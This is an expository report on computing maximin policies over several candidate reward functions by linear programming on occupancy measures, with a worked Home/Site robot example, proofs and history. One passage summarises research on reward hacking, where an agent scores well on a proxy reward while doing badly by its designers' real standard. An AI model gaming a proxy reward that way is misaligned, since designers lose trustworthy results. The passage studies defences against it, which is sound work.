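# Maximin policies for several candidate reward functions, computed by linear programming over occupancy measures

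## What problem does a maximin policy solve?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices in an environment governed partly by chance. The usual task is to find the policy, or way of choosing actions, that collects the most reward. This assumes a single reward function, but designers often have several. They may not know which one is right, several people with different tastes may judge the result, or an opponent may influence which one applies. A maximin policy makes the reward in the worst of these cases as high as possible. If the designers know how the environment behaves and have a finite list of reward functions, they can compute such a policy exactly by linear programming.

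### States, actions and returns

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a table of transition probabilities, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A start distribution p_0 gives the probability of beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

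A reward function r attaches a number r(s, a) to each action in each state. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always picks one action per state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the return, the expected discounted sum

R(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ].

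The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away γ¹⁰ times as much, so the infinite sum stays finite. Some papers, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ. This scales every return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, but returns from papers that use different conventions can't be compared directly.

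A very small MDP will do for most purposes here. A robot starts at Home, with γ = 1/2. At each step it may stay, or leave for a place called Site, where it remains for ever. There are two candidate reward functions, meaning two reward functions that might be the right one:

- Candidate A pays 1 for each step of staying at Home.
- Candidate B pays 3 for each step at Site.

The robot has a choice only at Home, so its only deterministic policies are to always stay and to leave at once. Always staying earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 under A and nothing under B. Leaving at once earns nothing under A. Under B, it earns 0 on the first step and 3 on each later step, for a discounted total of 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3.

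### The maximin objective

Suppose in general that there are K candidates, r_1 to r_K, and write R_k(π) for the return of policy π under r_k. The transition probabilities are known and the same for all of them. Call the lowest of the K returns the policy's guarantee, since the policy earns at least that much in expectation whichever candidate turns out to be right. The problem is then to find

max over π of ( min over k of R_k(π) ).

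A policy that achieves the maximum is a maximin policy, and the guarantee it achieves is the maximin value.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Guarantee | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/2 |

Both deterministic policies guarantee only 0, because the robot must commit to a policy before it is settled which candidate applies. If it knew the candidate beforehand, it could stay under A and leave under B, and would always earn at least 2.

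An obvious objection is that the robot could compromise by staying for one step and then leaving. That earns 1 under A and 3/2 under B, so it guarantees 1. But the rule needs a clock, because it prescribes different actions at Home at different times, and a policy as defined above looks only at the current state. The restriction turns out to cost nothing. Grand-Clément proves that, for any finite list of candidates, policies that depend on the current state alone can do as well as policies that use the entire history of states and actions, provided they may randomise. (A robot that tosses a suitably weighted coin at Home does better than the one with the clock.)

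An ordinary MDP, with one reward function, always has a policy that is best from every starting state. With several candidate reward functions, there may be no such policy. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example with uncertain rewards. An agent that starts in the second state should never take the risky action there, but an agent equally likely to start in either state should take it half the time. A maximin problem therefore has to specify the start distribution.

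The maximin policy also depends on the scale of each candidate reward function. Multiplying a single reward function by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but multiplying candidate A by ten while leaving B alone does change the maximin policy. The new policy favours leaving much more, because a little staying now earns as much under A as a lot of staying did before. Since the minimum compares numbers across candidates, the designers have to put those numbers on a common scale for the comparison to be meaningful.

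### Why not take the average?

The simpler way to deal with several candidates is to give each a weight and maximise the weighted average of the returns. Returns are linear in the rewards, so this average equals the return under a single reward function, the weighted average of the candidates. As Grand-Clément observes, the problem is then an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms solve and for which some deterministic policy is always optimal.

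That last fact is why averaging fails for the robot. With equal weights, staying averages 1 and leaving averages 3/2, so the robot leaves, and it earns nothing if A was the right candidate. Changing the weights doesn't help. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, staying is worth 2w and leaving is worth 3(1 − w). If w is above 3/5, the robot always stays and earns nothing under B. If w is below 3/5, it leaves at once and earns nothing under A. At exactly 3/5, the two policies and every mixture of them have the same average, so the average gives no reason to choose one over another.

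The example is extreme, since no single action earns anything under both candidates. In milder cases, maximin and the plain average may agree. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid with two routes. The top route earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, and the bottom route earns 90 under both. Maximin picks the bottom route, which guarantees 90. The plain average also favors the bottom route, at 90 against 85 for the top. The top route has the higher weighted average only if the first reward function gets more than two thirds of the weight, and even then it guarantees only 70.

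### Who chooses the reward function?

The formula is the same whatever the reason for having several candidates, and people have arrived at it from quite different problems. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) started with a robot that must cross a building it has already mapped and reach a goal while an adversary places sensors to detect it. The planner knows what each sensor would see from each position, but not which positions the adversary will use. Each possible placement therefore gives one cost function, with a cost for movement and an extra cost for cells within a sensor's view. In their laser-tag example, the adversary could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, which makes 32 candidates.

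The adversary places the sensors after the planner has fixed the policy, so the planner should assume the most damaging placement. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it cannot learn along the way which candidate reward function it faces. Throughout the basic problem, the agent likewise does not observe its rewards while acting. The planner minimises the worst expected cost, so the adversary may know the probabilities the robot uses but not the outcomes of its random choices.

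McMahan and colleagues look for the policy that minimizes the highest cost. Treating costs as negative rewards makes this the maximin problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this equivalence in its proof that the "reward-robust" objective is a special case of a broader one. McMahan and colleagues' robot problems also have no discounting, because every path eventually ends at a goal, but they note that multiplying the transition probabilities by γ adapts the method to discounted problems.

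The same paper gives an interpretation without an enemy. Three human judges score a robot in an industrial welding competition. One favours speed, another low power consumption, and the third precision, and each can eliminate a robot. A robot that two judges rate highly still loses if the third eliminates it, so only the lowest score counts. This case involves no uncertainty, because all three reward functions are correct at once and the minimum comes from the rules of the competition.

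Some work on language models uses a similar objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's stated preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. A single reward model obscures disagreements between people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead uses a separate reward function for each group of people and trains one model to maximise the lowest group's reward, minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The justification is the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a paper on the same objective, notes that the worst-off group may well be a minority.

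Huang and colleagues start from a designer who is unsure of the true reward function. Their agent has watched an expert and assumes that the expert's behaviour is within some margin of optimal under that function. It keeps every reward function that fits this assumption. In the two-route example, the expert takes the top route. With a margin of 25, both reward functions fit, since the top route falls only 20 short of the best under the less favourable one. An agent that must match the expert under each reward function would also take the top route. The maximin agent takes the bottom route, because it uses the expert's behaviour only to determine which reward functions are possible and is not required to imitate the expert.

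One experiment used grids of coloured terrain, where the reward for crossing a cell depends on its terrain type. The expert's map was 10 by 10 and had four types of terrain. The agent then planned on a 50 by 50 map with a fifth type that the expert had never encountered. The maximin policy avoided the fifth type entirely and otherwise roughly followed the expert's preferences. Avoiding the new terrain is sensible if it might be lava but unnecessary if it is grass, and the agent cannot tell which it is from the demonstrations.

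More evidence makes the agent less cautious. In a second experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on either side of the centre. After seeing one expert avoid the left-hand block, it stayed in a narrow strip between the two. After also seeing a second expert move freely past the right-hand block, it went further to the right. The second expert's behaviour had ruled out some reward functions, which improved the worst case.

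Liu and colleagues apply this reading to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a proxy reward while doing badly by the designers' real standard. They assume that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy across the situations that a trusted reference policy visits, and they maximise the return under the worst reward function that satisfies this assumption. The correlation doesn't limit the reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily low, which gives the agent a strong reason to avoid them. Across five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimises the proxy itself and penalises departures from the reference policy. Their theoretical guarantee, like Huang and colleagues' and the one in the robot example, holds only if the true reward function is among the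 candidates. Otherwise, the true return can fall below the maximin value.

### Linear programs and convex hulls

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations or inequalities. Purdue University's course notes *simplex geometry* include a small example. With the sign of the expression reversed, the problem is to maximise x_1 + 2x_2 subject to x_1 ≥ 0, x_2 ≥ 0, x_1 ≤ 3, −x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 7 and −2x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2. The constraints define a five-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 5), (1, 4) and (0, 2). The expression equals 0, 3, 13, 9 and 4 at these corners, so the maximum is 13, at (3, 5).

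If a linear program over a bounded region has a solution, then some corner is a solution, so it is enough to check the corners. This is because a linear expression rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along any straight line. From any point that is not a corner, we can move along a line without making the objective worse until we reach an edge, then move along the edge until we reach a corner. Real problems have far too many corners to list, but good algorithms find the best one without listing them.

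The region in the example is also the convex hull of its five corners. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines a set as convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the points are pins in a board, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The robot's two deterministic policies give the points (2, 0) and (0, 3) when plotted by their returns under A and B, and the convex hull of these points is the line segment between them.

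The maximin problem is not a linear program when its unknowns are the probabilities that make up a policy, because returns contain products of those probabilities. For example, if the robot stays at Home with probability p at each step, the chance that it is still there after three steps is p³. The constraints on the policy are linear, but a linear program also needs a linear expression for the returns, which requires different unknowns.

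## How can a policy be written as a list of visit frequencies?

Returns are linear when the unknowns are visit counts. A policy gives the probability that the robot leaves Home when it is there, while a visit count measures how often it leaves Home over the whole run. Visit counts obey simple linear equations, even though they depend on chance and on everything the robot does elsewhere.

### Counting visits

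The occupancy measure μ of a policy has one entry for every state s and action a:

μ(s, a) = Pr(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ Pr(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² Pr(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + …

The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts γᵗ. Other names for μ are "state-action frequencies" and "occupation measure". Grand-Clément notes that one can treat 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after each step. Then γᵗ is the probability that the run lasts until step t, and μ(s, a) is an ordinary, undiscounted expected count over a run of random length.

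The agent takes exactly one action per step, so the entries of μ add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every entry by 1 − γ, which turns μ into a probability distribution. This report does not scale the entries, so for the robot, with γ = 1/2, they add up to 2.

The robot's list has three entries, for staying at Home, leaving Home, and being at Site, where it has no choice of action. If it always stays, the list is (2, 0, 0). If it leaves at once, the list is (0, 1, 1), because it leaves at step 0, which has weight 1, and the weights of the later steps at Site sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1.

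### The flow constraints

Three nonnegative numbers that add up to 2 need not be a possible list. The robot can't spend time at Site without having left Home, for instance. To find the exact restrictions, pick a state s′ and count the visits to it. Step 0 contributes the start probability p_0(s′). Any later visit, at step t + 1, follows some action a in some state s at step t, so

Pr(s_{t+1} = s′) = Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) P(s, a, s′).

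Multiply both sides by γᵗ⁺¹ and add up over all t. The sum on the right is γ times the entries of μ weighted by transition probabilities. The result is one equation for each state s′:

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a).

These are the flow constraints. The left side is the visits that leave s′, since each visit ends with some action, and the right side is the start probability plus the discounted visits that arrive. Adding the equations over all states shows that total visits equal 1 plus γ times total visits, so the constraints already force the total to be 1/(1 − γ).

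The robot has two equations:

- Home: stay + leave = 1 + ½ stay
- Site: Site = ½ (leave + Site)

If b is the leave entry, the equations give stay = 2 − 2b and Site = b, so b determines the other two entries. No entry is negative as long as b is between 0 and 1. Since the robot can leave only once, b is the expected discount factor on its departure, which is 1 if it leaves at once, 1/2 if it leaves one step later, and 0 if it never leaves.

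### The return is a weighted sum

At step t the agent expects to earn Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a). Discount this, add up over t and collect the terms for each pair (s, a), and the return becomes

R(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r(s, a).

We can change the order of summation because discounting makes the series converge absolutely (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*). The robot earns 2 − 2b under candidate A and 3b under candidate B, and both are straight lines in b.

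Returns are not linear in the policy's own probabilities. If the robot stays with probability p at each step, its return under A is 2p/(2 − p). At p = 1/2 the return is 2/3, whereas the average of the returns from always staying and from leaving at once is 1.

| Policy | Stay | Leave (b) | Site | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay once, then leave | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
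| Leave with probability 1/3 at each step | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Leave with probability 1/2 at each step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The flow constraints do not depend on the reward function, so the set of feasible lists is the same for all K candidates. A single list gives the policy's return under every candidate, using a different weighted sum of its entries for each. If the transition probabilities were also uncertain, one list would no longer describe the policy in every case, because the constraints depend on them.

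### From frequencies back to a policy

The derivation above shows that every policy produces a list satisfying the flow constraints. A linear program is useful only if the converse also holds, meaning every feasible list comes from some policy.

Take any nonnegative numbers μ(s, a) that satisfy the flow constraints. Write m(s) for the total Σ_a μ(s, a), and wherever m(s) > 0 let

π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / m(s).

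Where m(s) = 0, choose the probabilities freely. The claim is that the occupancy measure of this policy is exactly μ.

In every state μ(s, a) = m(s) π(a|s), since both sides are zero when m(s) = 0. Substituting this into the flow constraints gives

m(s′) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_s m(s) L(s, s′),

where L(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s, a, s′) is the chance that an agent following π moves from s to s′. Now let n(s) be the discounted number of visits that π really makes to s. Because π is a policy, n satisfies the same equations. Subtract one set from the other, and the difference D = m − n satisfies D(s′) = γ Σ_s D(s) L(s, s′). Take absolute values and add over s′. The probabilities L(s, s′) add up to 1 over s′, so Σ|D| ≤ γ Σ|D|. As γ is less than 1, this is possible only if D is zero everywhere. So m and n agree, and multiplying by π(a|s) gives back μ.

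For the robot, the formula makes the probability of leaving b/(2 − b). With b = 2/3 this is 1/2, as in the table.

Wu and colleagues also show that a policy has the occupancy measure μ if and only if it follows the ratio in every state that the agent visits. In the remaining states it may do anything. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the correspondence as a theorem from Puterman's textbook, with the same free choice in unreachable states. This choice does not affect the expected reward as long as the model is right. Grand-Clément's version of the formula gives all actions equal probability in these states, so an agent that reached one because of an error in the model would act at random.

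Unvisited states also explain why averaging two policies is different from averaging their occupancy measures. Grand-Clément gives an example with five states. From the start, action 1 leads to a left room and action 2 to a right room. In the left room, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 to a dead end. In the right room, the actions are reversed. "Always take action 1" and "always take action 2" both reach the goal. But an agent that tosses a fair coin in every room reaches it only half the time, because the average includes each policy's action for the room it never enters, and that action leads to a dead end. If we average the two occupancy measures instead, the ratio formula gives a coin toss at the start, action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right room, so the agent always reaches the goal.

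### Why memory adds nothing

The derivation of the flow constraints used the probability of each state and action at each step, which is defined even for a policy whose actions depend on the time step or the whole history. The occupancy measure of such a policy therefore also satisfies the constraints. The ratio formula turns that measure into a "stationary" policy, one that depends only on the current state, with the same returns under every candidate. This is why stationary policies do as well as any others in the maximin problem.

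In the table, for example, the robot that stays once and then leaves has to keep track of time, and its list is (1, 1/2, 1/2). The ratio for leaving is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, and a robot that leaves with probability 1/3 at every step has the same list.

The two robots still behave differently. The one with the clock always earns exactly 1 under A. The other earns 1 on average, but it may leave immediately and earn nothing, or stay longer and earn nearly 2. An occupancy measure records only expected visit frequencies. These determine the expected return but not the spread of outcomes, so a designer who cares about the spread needs other information.

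According to *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018), Borkar discovered this result for discounted problems. His 1988 proof was for countable state spaces, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) observes that it carries over to much more general ones because it doesn't need continuity in the transition probabilities. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) also requires that the policy reset its memory at the start of every run, since otherwise the frequencies would vary between runs.

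### The corners are the deterministic policies

The flow constraints are linear equations, and no entry of μ can be negative or exceed 1/(1 − γ). The set of all occupancy measures is therefore a bounded region with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. For the robot, it is a line segment whose ends are the two deterministic policies, b = 0 (always stay) and b = 1 (leave at once). In general, the corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic stationary policies.

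A deterministic policy gives a corner because its μ can't be a weighted average of two other occupancy measures. If it were, both of the others would have to be zero wherever μ is zero, since their entries can't be negative. In every state they visit, the ratio formula would then give the deterministic policy's action, so both would equal μ, which contradicts the assumption that they differ from it.

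Conversely, every corner of the region gives a deterministic policy. A corner of a region defined by linear equations and nonnegativity has at most as many positive entries as there are independent equations. If it had more, one could shift them slightly in some direction, or in the opposite direction, without breaking an equation, so the point would lie in the middle of a segment within the region. The flow constraint for a state the agent never visits is 0 = 0 and can be dropped, which leaves one equation per visited state. Every visited state needs at least one positive entry, so at a corner each has exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there.

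*Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (Wolfe and Dantzig, 1959) used a counting argument of this kind for long-run average costs. Wu and colleagues have a shorter proof. Every corner is the unique best point for some linear objective, that objective is a reward function, and every MDP with one reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so every corner comes from a deterministic policy. Their proof relies on the known result that a deterministic optimal policy exists, whereas the counting argument also proves that result, because a linear objective always has a best point at a corner.

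There can be fewer corners than deterministic policies. In the five-state example, there are eight ways to fix an action at the start and in each of the two rooms, but only four distinct routes, because each policy takes the agent into only one room and the action fixed for the other has no effect.

### A fixed number of steps

Some tasks end after a set number of steps. There the discounted total is no longer the natural unknown, and each time step gets its own list. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, write d_t(s, a) for the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The flow constraints become

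- Σ_a d_0(s, a) = p_0(s) for every state s, and
- Σ_a d_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} d_t(s, a) P(s, a, s′) for every state s′ and every step before the last.

The return is the sum of d_t(s, a) r_t(s, a) over steps, states and actions. The reward and the transition probabilities may change from step to step. Dividing d_t(s, a) by its total over actions gives the probability that the policy takes action a in state s at step t. Guo and Laurière prove that if a feasible list has a value within ε of the best, the policy it gives is also within ε of the best.

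The policy must now depend on the time as well as the state. For example, with three steps and no discounting, "stay once, then leave" produces one stay, one departure and one step at Site. A robot with the same staying probability p at every step departs at some point with probability 1 − p³. That equals 1 only if p = 0, and then the robot never stays, so no fixed p gives the same counts. This problem doesn't arise with discounting, because a run that may stop after any step with the same probability always has the same expected number of steps left. Grand-Clément treats the finite case as a special case of the general one by giving every step its own copy of all the states, so that a state already includes the time.

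Writing a policy as a list of visit frequencies makes it easy to add requirements. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) require agents to complete a formally specified task with at least a given probability. They enlarge the state to record progress on the task, so the requirement becomes one more linear inequality on the frequencies.

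### Long-run averages

In other problems the designer cares about the average reward per step over an endless run. The natural unknown is x(s, a), the long-run fraction of steps at which the agent takes action a in state s. The fractions add up to 1, and visits to each state must balance:

Σ_a x(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) x(s, a).

γ and the start distribution have both disappeared, which causes problems. The first is that the fractions may not exist. If a policy alternates between two actions and each spell is twice as long as the last, the fraction of time spent on each action never converges. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) restricts its definition to policies for which the limit exists.

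The usual remedy is to assume that the MDP is unichain, meaning that under every stationary policy the agent ends up circulating in a single set of states, wherever it started. The starting state then doesn't matter, and the correspondence with policies still holds. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves under this assumption that the corners again correspond to the deterministic policies. It argues that randomising in some state is equivalent to tossing a coin on each return to that state to choose which of two policies to follow until the next return. The agent's frequencies are then a weighted average of those of the two policies, and so not a corner. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, make the stronger assumption that the agent's state distribution converges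 at a common rate under all policies.

The robot breaks both assumptions, since it can stay at Home forever or end up at Site forever. Its balance equation for Home is stay + leave = stay, so leave = 0, and any split between Home and Site is feasible. For a half-and-half split, the ratio formula makes the robot stay whenever it is at Home, and since it starts there, it never reaches Site. The robot can attain this split by tossing a coin at the first step and either leaving or staying forever. No stationary policy can do so, because it must use the same rule at every step and therefore either never leaves or is certain to leave eventually. With discounting, the same coin toss gives b = 1/2, and leaving with probability 1/3 at every step gives exactly the same value. For MDPs that are not unichain there are larger linear programs with extra variables, but *Steady-State Planning in Expected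 Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) reports that even their solutions don't match stationary policies one to one.

### Where the idea came from

The average version came first, from work on inventory control. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) used as unknowns x_ij, the joint probabilities that the system is in state i and the decision is j. He wanted an alternative to Bellman's functional equation, which works with the value of each state. When the article appeared in *Management Science* in April 1960, Manne added that the close link between dynamic and linear programming was interesting whatever its computational merits. A note in the same issue, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, uses the properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution involves no randomisation.

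In November 1959, Wolfe and Dantzig, at the RAND Corporation, credited the formulation to Manne, d'Epenoux and Oliver. They extended it to cases where the options in a state are all the transition probabilities that satisfy given linear inequalities, rather than a finite list. Derman (1962) showed, for several control problems, that the optimal rules belong to a restricted class and that linear programs can find them.

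D'Epenoux introduced the discounted version, which has a start distribution and γ in its constraints, in a 1960 publication in French. *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (d'Epenoux, 1963) presented it in English as a synthesis of dynamic and linear programming for the same kind of stock-ordering model that Manne had used.

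## What is the linear program for a finite list of reward functions?

In terms of visit counts, the maximin problem is to choose an occupancy measure μ that maximises the lowest of the K sums Σ μ(s, a) r_k(s, a). The flow constraints and the individual sums are linear in μ, but the minimum of the sums is not, because it has a kink wherever a different candidate's sum becomes the lowest. For the robot, the quantity to maximise is the smaller of 2 − 2b and 3b, which rises with b and then falls.

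### One extra variable

The standard remedy is to add an unknown number t and require it to be no higher than any of the returns. The program is then to maximise t subject to

- t ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_k(s, a) for every candidate k = 1, …, K,
- Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′, and
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The objective and constraints are linear in μ and t. For any feasible μ, the K inequalities on t all hold if and only if t is at most the smallest of the K returns. The largest t that μ allows is therefore that smallest return, which is the guarantee of its policy. Maximising over μ and t together gives the best attainable guarantee, the maximin value.

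At an optimal solution, at least one of the K inequalities must hold with equality, since otherwise t could be increased. A candidate is binding if its inequality holds with equality. The maximin policy earns exactly the maximin value under each binding candidate and more under the rest.

The trick works only because the objective is a minimum. If the designers wanted the highest of the K returns to be as high as possible, t would have to lie below at least one return rather than below all of them, and linear constraints can't express "at least one". (That problem is easy for another reason. Solve K ordinary MDPs and keep the best result.)

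### Solving the robot's program

The robot's unknowns are its three visit counts and t. Besides the flow constraints and nonnegativity, the program requires t ≤ stay for candidate A and t ≤ 3 Site for candidate B. Since stay = 2 − 2b and Site = b, where b is the leave entry, these become t ≤ 2 − 2b and t ≤ 3b. While b is small, candidate B is the lower one and leaving sooner raises the guarantee. Once b is large, candidate A is the lower one and leaving sooner reduces it. The best point is where the two lines cross:

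2 − 2b = 3b, so b = 2/5 and t = 6/5.

The visit counts are 6/5 for staying, 2/5 for leaving and 2/5 for Site, which add up to the required 2. Leaving accounts for (2/5)/(8/5) = 1/4 of the visits to Home, so the maximin policy leaves Home with probability 1/4 at every step. It guarantees 6/5, compared with 1 for the robot with the clock.

Setting the returns equal doesn't always work. Suppose candidate A also paid 4 for each step at Site. The return under A would then be 2 − 2b + 4b = 2 + 2b, which is above 3b for every possible b. The robot should leave at once, earning 4 under A and 3 under B, and only B is binding. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that maximin solutions typically equalise the returns, but one of their test environments has no efficient policy that does so. The linear program handles both cases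 without having to guess which candidates will bind.

### The steps in general

1. Write one flow constraint for each state, from the transition probabilities, the start distribution and γ.
2. Write one inequality for each candidate, from its reward table.
3. Give the program to a linear programming solver, which returns μ and t.
4. In each state the policy visits, set π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} μ(s, a′). In the other states, choose any action.
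5. Compute the return of π under each r_k separately, and confirm that the lowest one equals t.

Many solvers assume that every unknown is nonnegative unless the user specifies otherwise, but t can be negative. If every reward in the robot example were lower by 3, each return would fall by 3 × 2 = 6 and the maximin value would be −24/5. The best policy would be the same, but a solver that required t ≥ 0 would report that the program has no solution. Rounding can also cause errors. The solver may return a total visit count of 10⁻¹² instead of 0 for a state that the policy never visits, and dividing two numbers of that size produces meaningless probabilities. It is safer to treat very small totals as zero and assign a sensible default action in those states.

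Step 5 should use a different calculation from the program, so that a mistake in building the constraints will show up. The usual one works with v(s), the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. For the robot under candidate A, staying has probability 3/4, pays 1, and leaves the robot at Home one step later, so

v(Home) = ¾ (1 + ½ v(Home)), which gives v(Home) = 6/5.

Under candidate B, a robot at Site collects 3 at every step, so v(Site) = 6. From Home, v(Home) = ¾ · ½ v(Home) + ¼ · ½ · 6, which also gives 6/5. Both values at Home match t. This shows that the policy achieves the stated guarantee, but not that the guarantee is the highest possible, which the dual program proves.

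### Matrix form

Solvers take the program as arrays of numbers. Put the entries of μ in one long column, with a position for each pair (s, a). Let F be the matrix with one row per state s′ and one column per pair (s, a), whose entry is 1 − γP(s, a, s′) if s = s′ and −γP(s, a, s′) otherwise. Let G be the matrix with one row per candidate, containing that candidate's rewards. With **1** as a column of K ones, the program is

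maximise t subject to Fμ = p_0, Gμ − t**1** ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0.

For the robot the whole program fits in four rows:

| Row | stay | leave | Site | t | Relation | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow at Home | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | = | 1 |
| Flow at Site | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | = | 0 |
| Candidate A | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | ≥ | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | ≥ | 0 |

In general, the table has one row per state, one row per candidate, one column per state-action pair, and one column for t. Each new candidate adds one row and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. It can only lower the maximin value or leave it the same, because each policy's worst-case return is now a minimum over one more reward function.

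Some algorithms accept only equations in nonnegative unknowns. Park and colleagues convert the program to that form by writing t as the difference of two nonnegative numbers and introducing a slack δ_k for each candidate, equal to the return under candidate k minus t. The robot's program then has four equations in seven unknowns. In the solution, candidate k is binding if δ_k = 0, and otherwise δ_k measures how far it is from binding.

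### The same program in three papers

McMahan and colleagues work with costs, so their program minimizes an extra variable z that must be at least as high as every candidate's cost. Substituting z = −t and replacing costs with negative rewards gives the program above, without the discounting. They derive it from a matrix game between the planner and an adversary, with one row for each deterministic policy and one column for each cost function. A problem with n states and m actions has mⁿ deterministic policies, but they avoid writing out the game by representing the planner's mixture of policies as a single list of visit frequencies.

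Park and colleagues want fairness among several objectives that all apply at once, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. They call the maximin problem over visit frequencies P0. P0-LP is the version with the extra variable, which they write as c. One of their examples has a single state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under the two reward functions. With one state, the flow constraints require only that the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). Taking γ = 1/2 again, the solution divides the 2 visits equally between the first two actions, for a total reward of 3 under each reward function. Always taking the third action would give a total of only 2 under each.

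Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 start with an arbitrary set of reward functions and a single constraint, that t is at most the lowest return over the set. For a finite set of K reward functions, this constraint splits into K inequalities and gives the program above, but a polytope or another convex set needs further work. Rewards in the notes may also depend on the next state s′. Replacing r(s, a, s′) with its average over s′, weighted by P(s, a, s′), gives the same program.

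### What the designers must supply

The program's inputs are the transition probabilities, all K reward tables, the start distribution and γ. Unlike a weighted average of the rewards, it doesn't need a probability for each candidate.

The transition probabilities must be exact, because they determine which lists of visit counts are possible. Park and colleagues note that solving P0-LP requires knowing the transitions and rewards beforehand, and they spend most of their paper on a method that learns from experience.

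Every reward table must be complete, and the relative size of its numbers matters. In the robot experiments of McMahan and colleagues, the penalty for moving one cell in a straight line is 1, and being in view of a sensor adds between 10 and 20, depending on the distance. They note that this ratio determines how far the planner will detour to avoid being seen. The ratio is an input to the linear program, so someone has to choose it.

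The start distribution can change the maximin policy. Suppose the robot begins at Home or at Site with equal probability. The flow constraints then give stay = 1 − 2b and Site = 1 + b, so the returns are 1 − 2b under A and 3 + 3b under B. The return under A is always lower, so the best choice is b = 0. A robot that starts at Home should now never leave, whereas before it left with probability 1/4, because the chance of starting at Site already makes the return under B higher than under A.

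### Ties

The robot's program has one solution, but it would have many if we replaced candidate A with a candidate C that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, wherever the robot is. Every policy has a return of 1 under C, so the guarantee is the smaller of 3b and 1, and any b from 1/3 to 1 maximizes it.

| Leave entry b | Chance of leaving at each step | Return under B | Return under C | Guarantee |
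|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody would choose the top row over the bottom one, yet a solver may return either, because both have t = 1.

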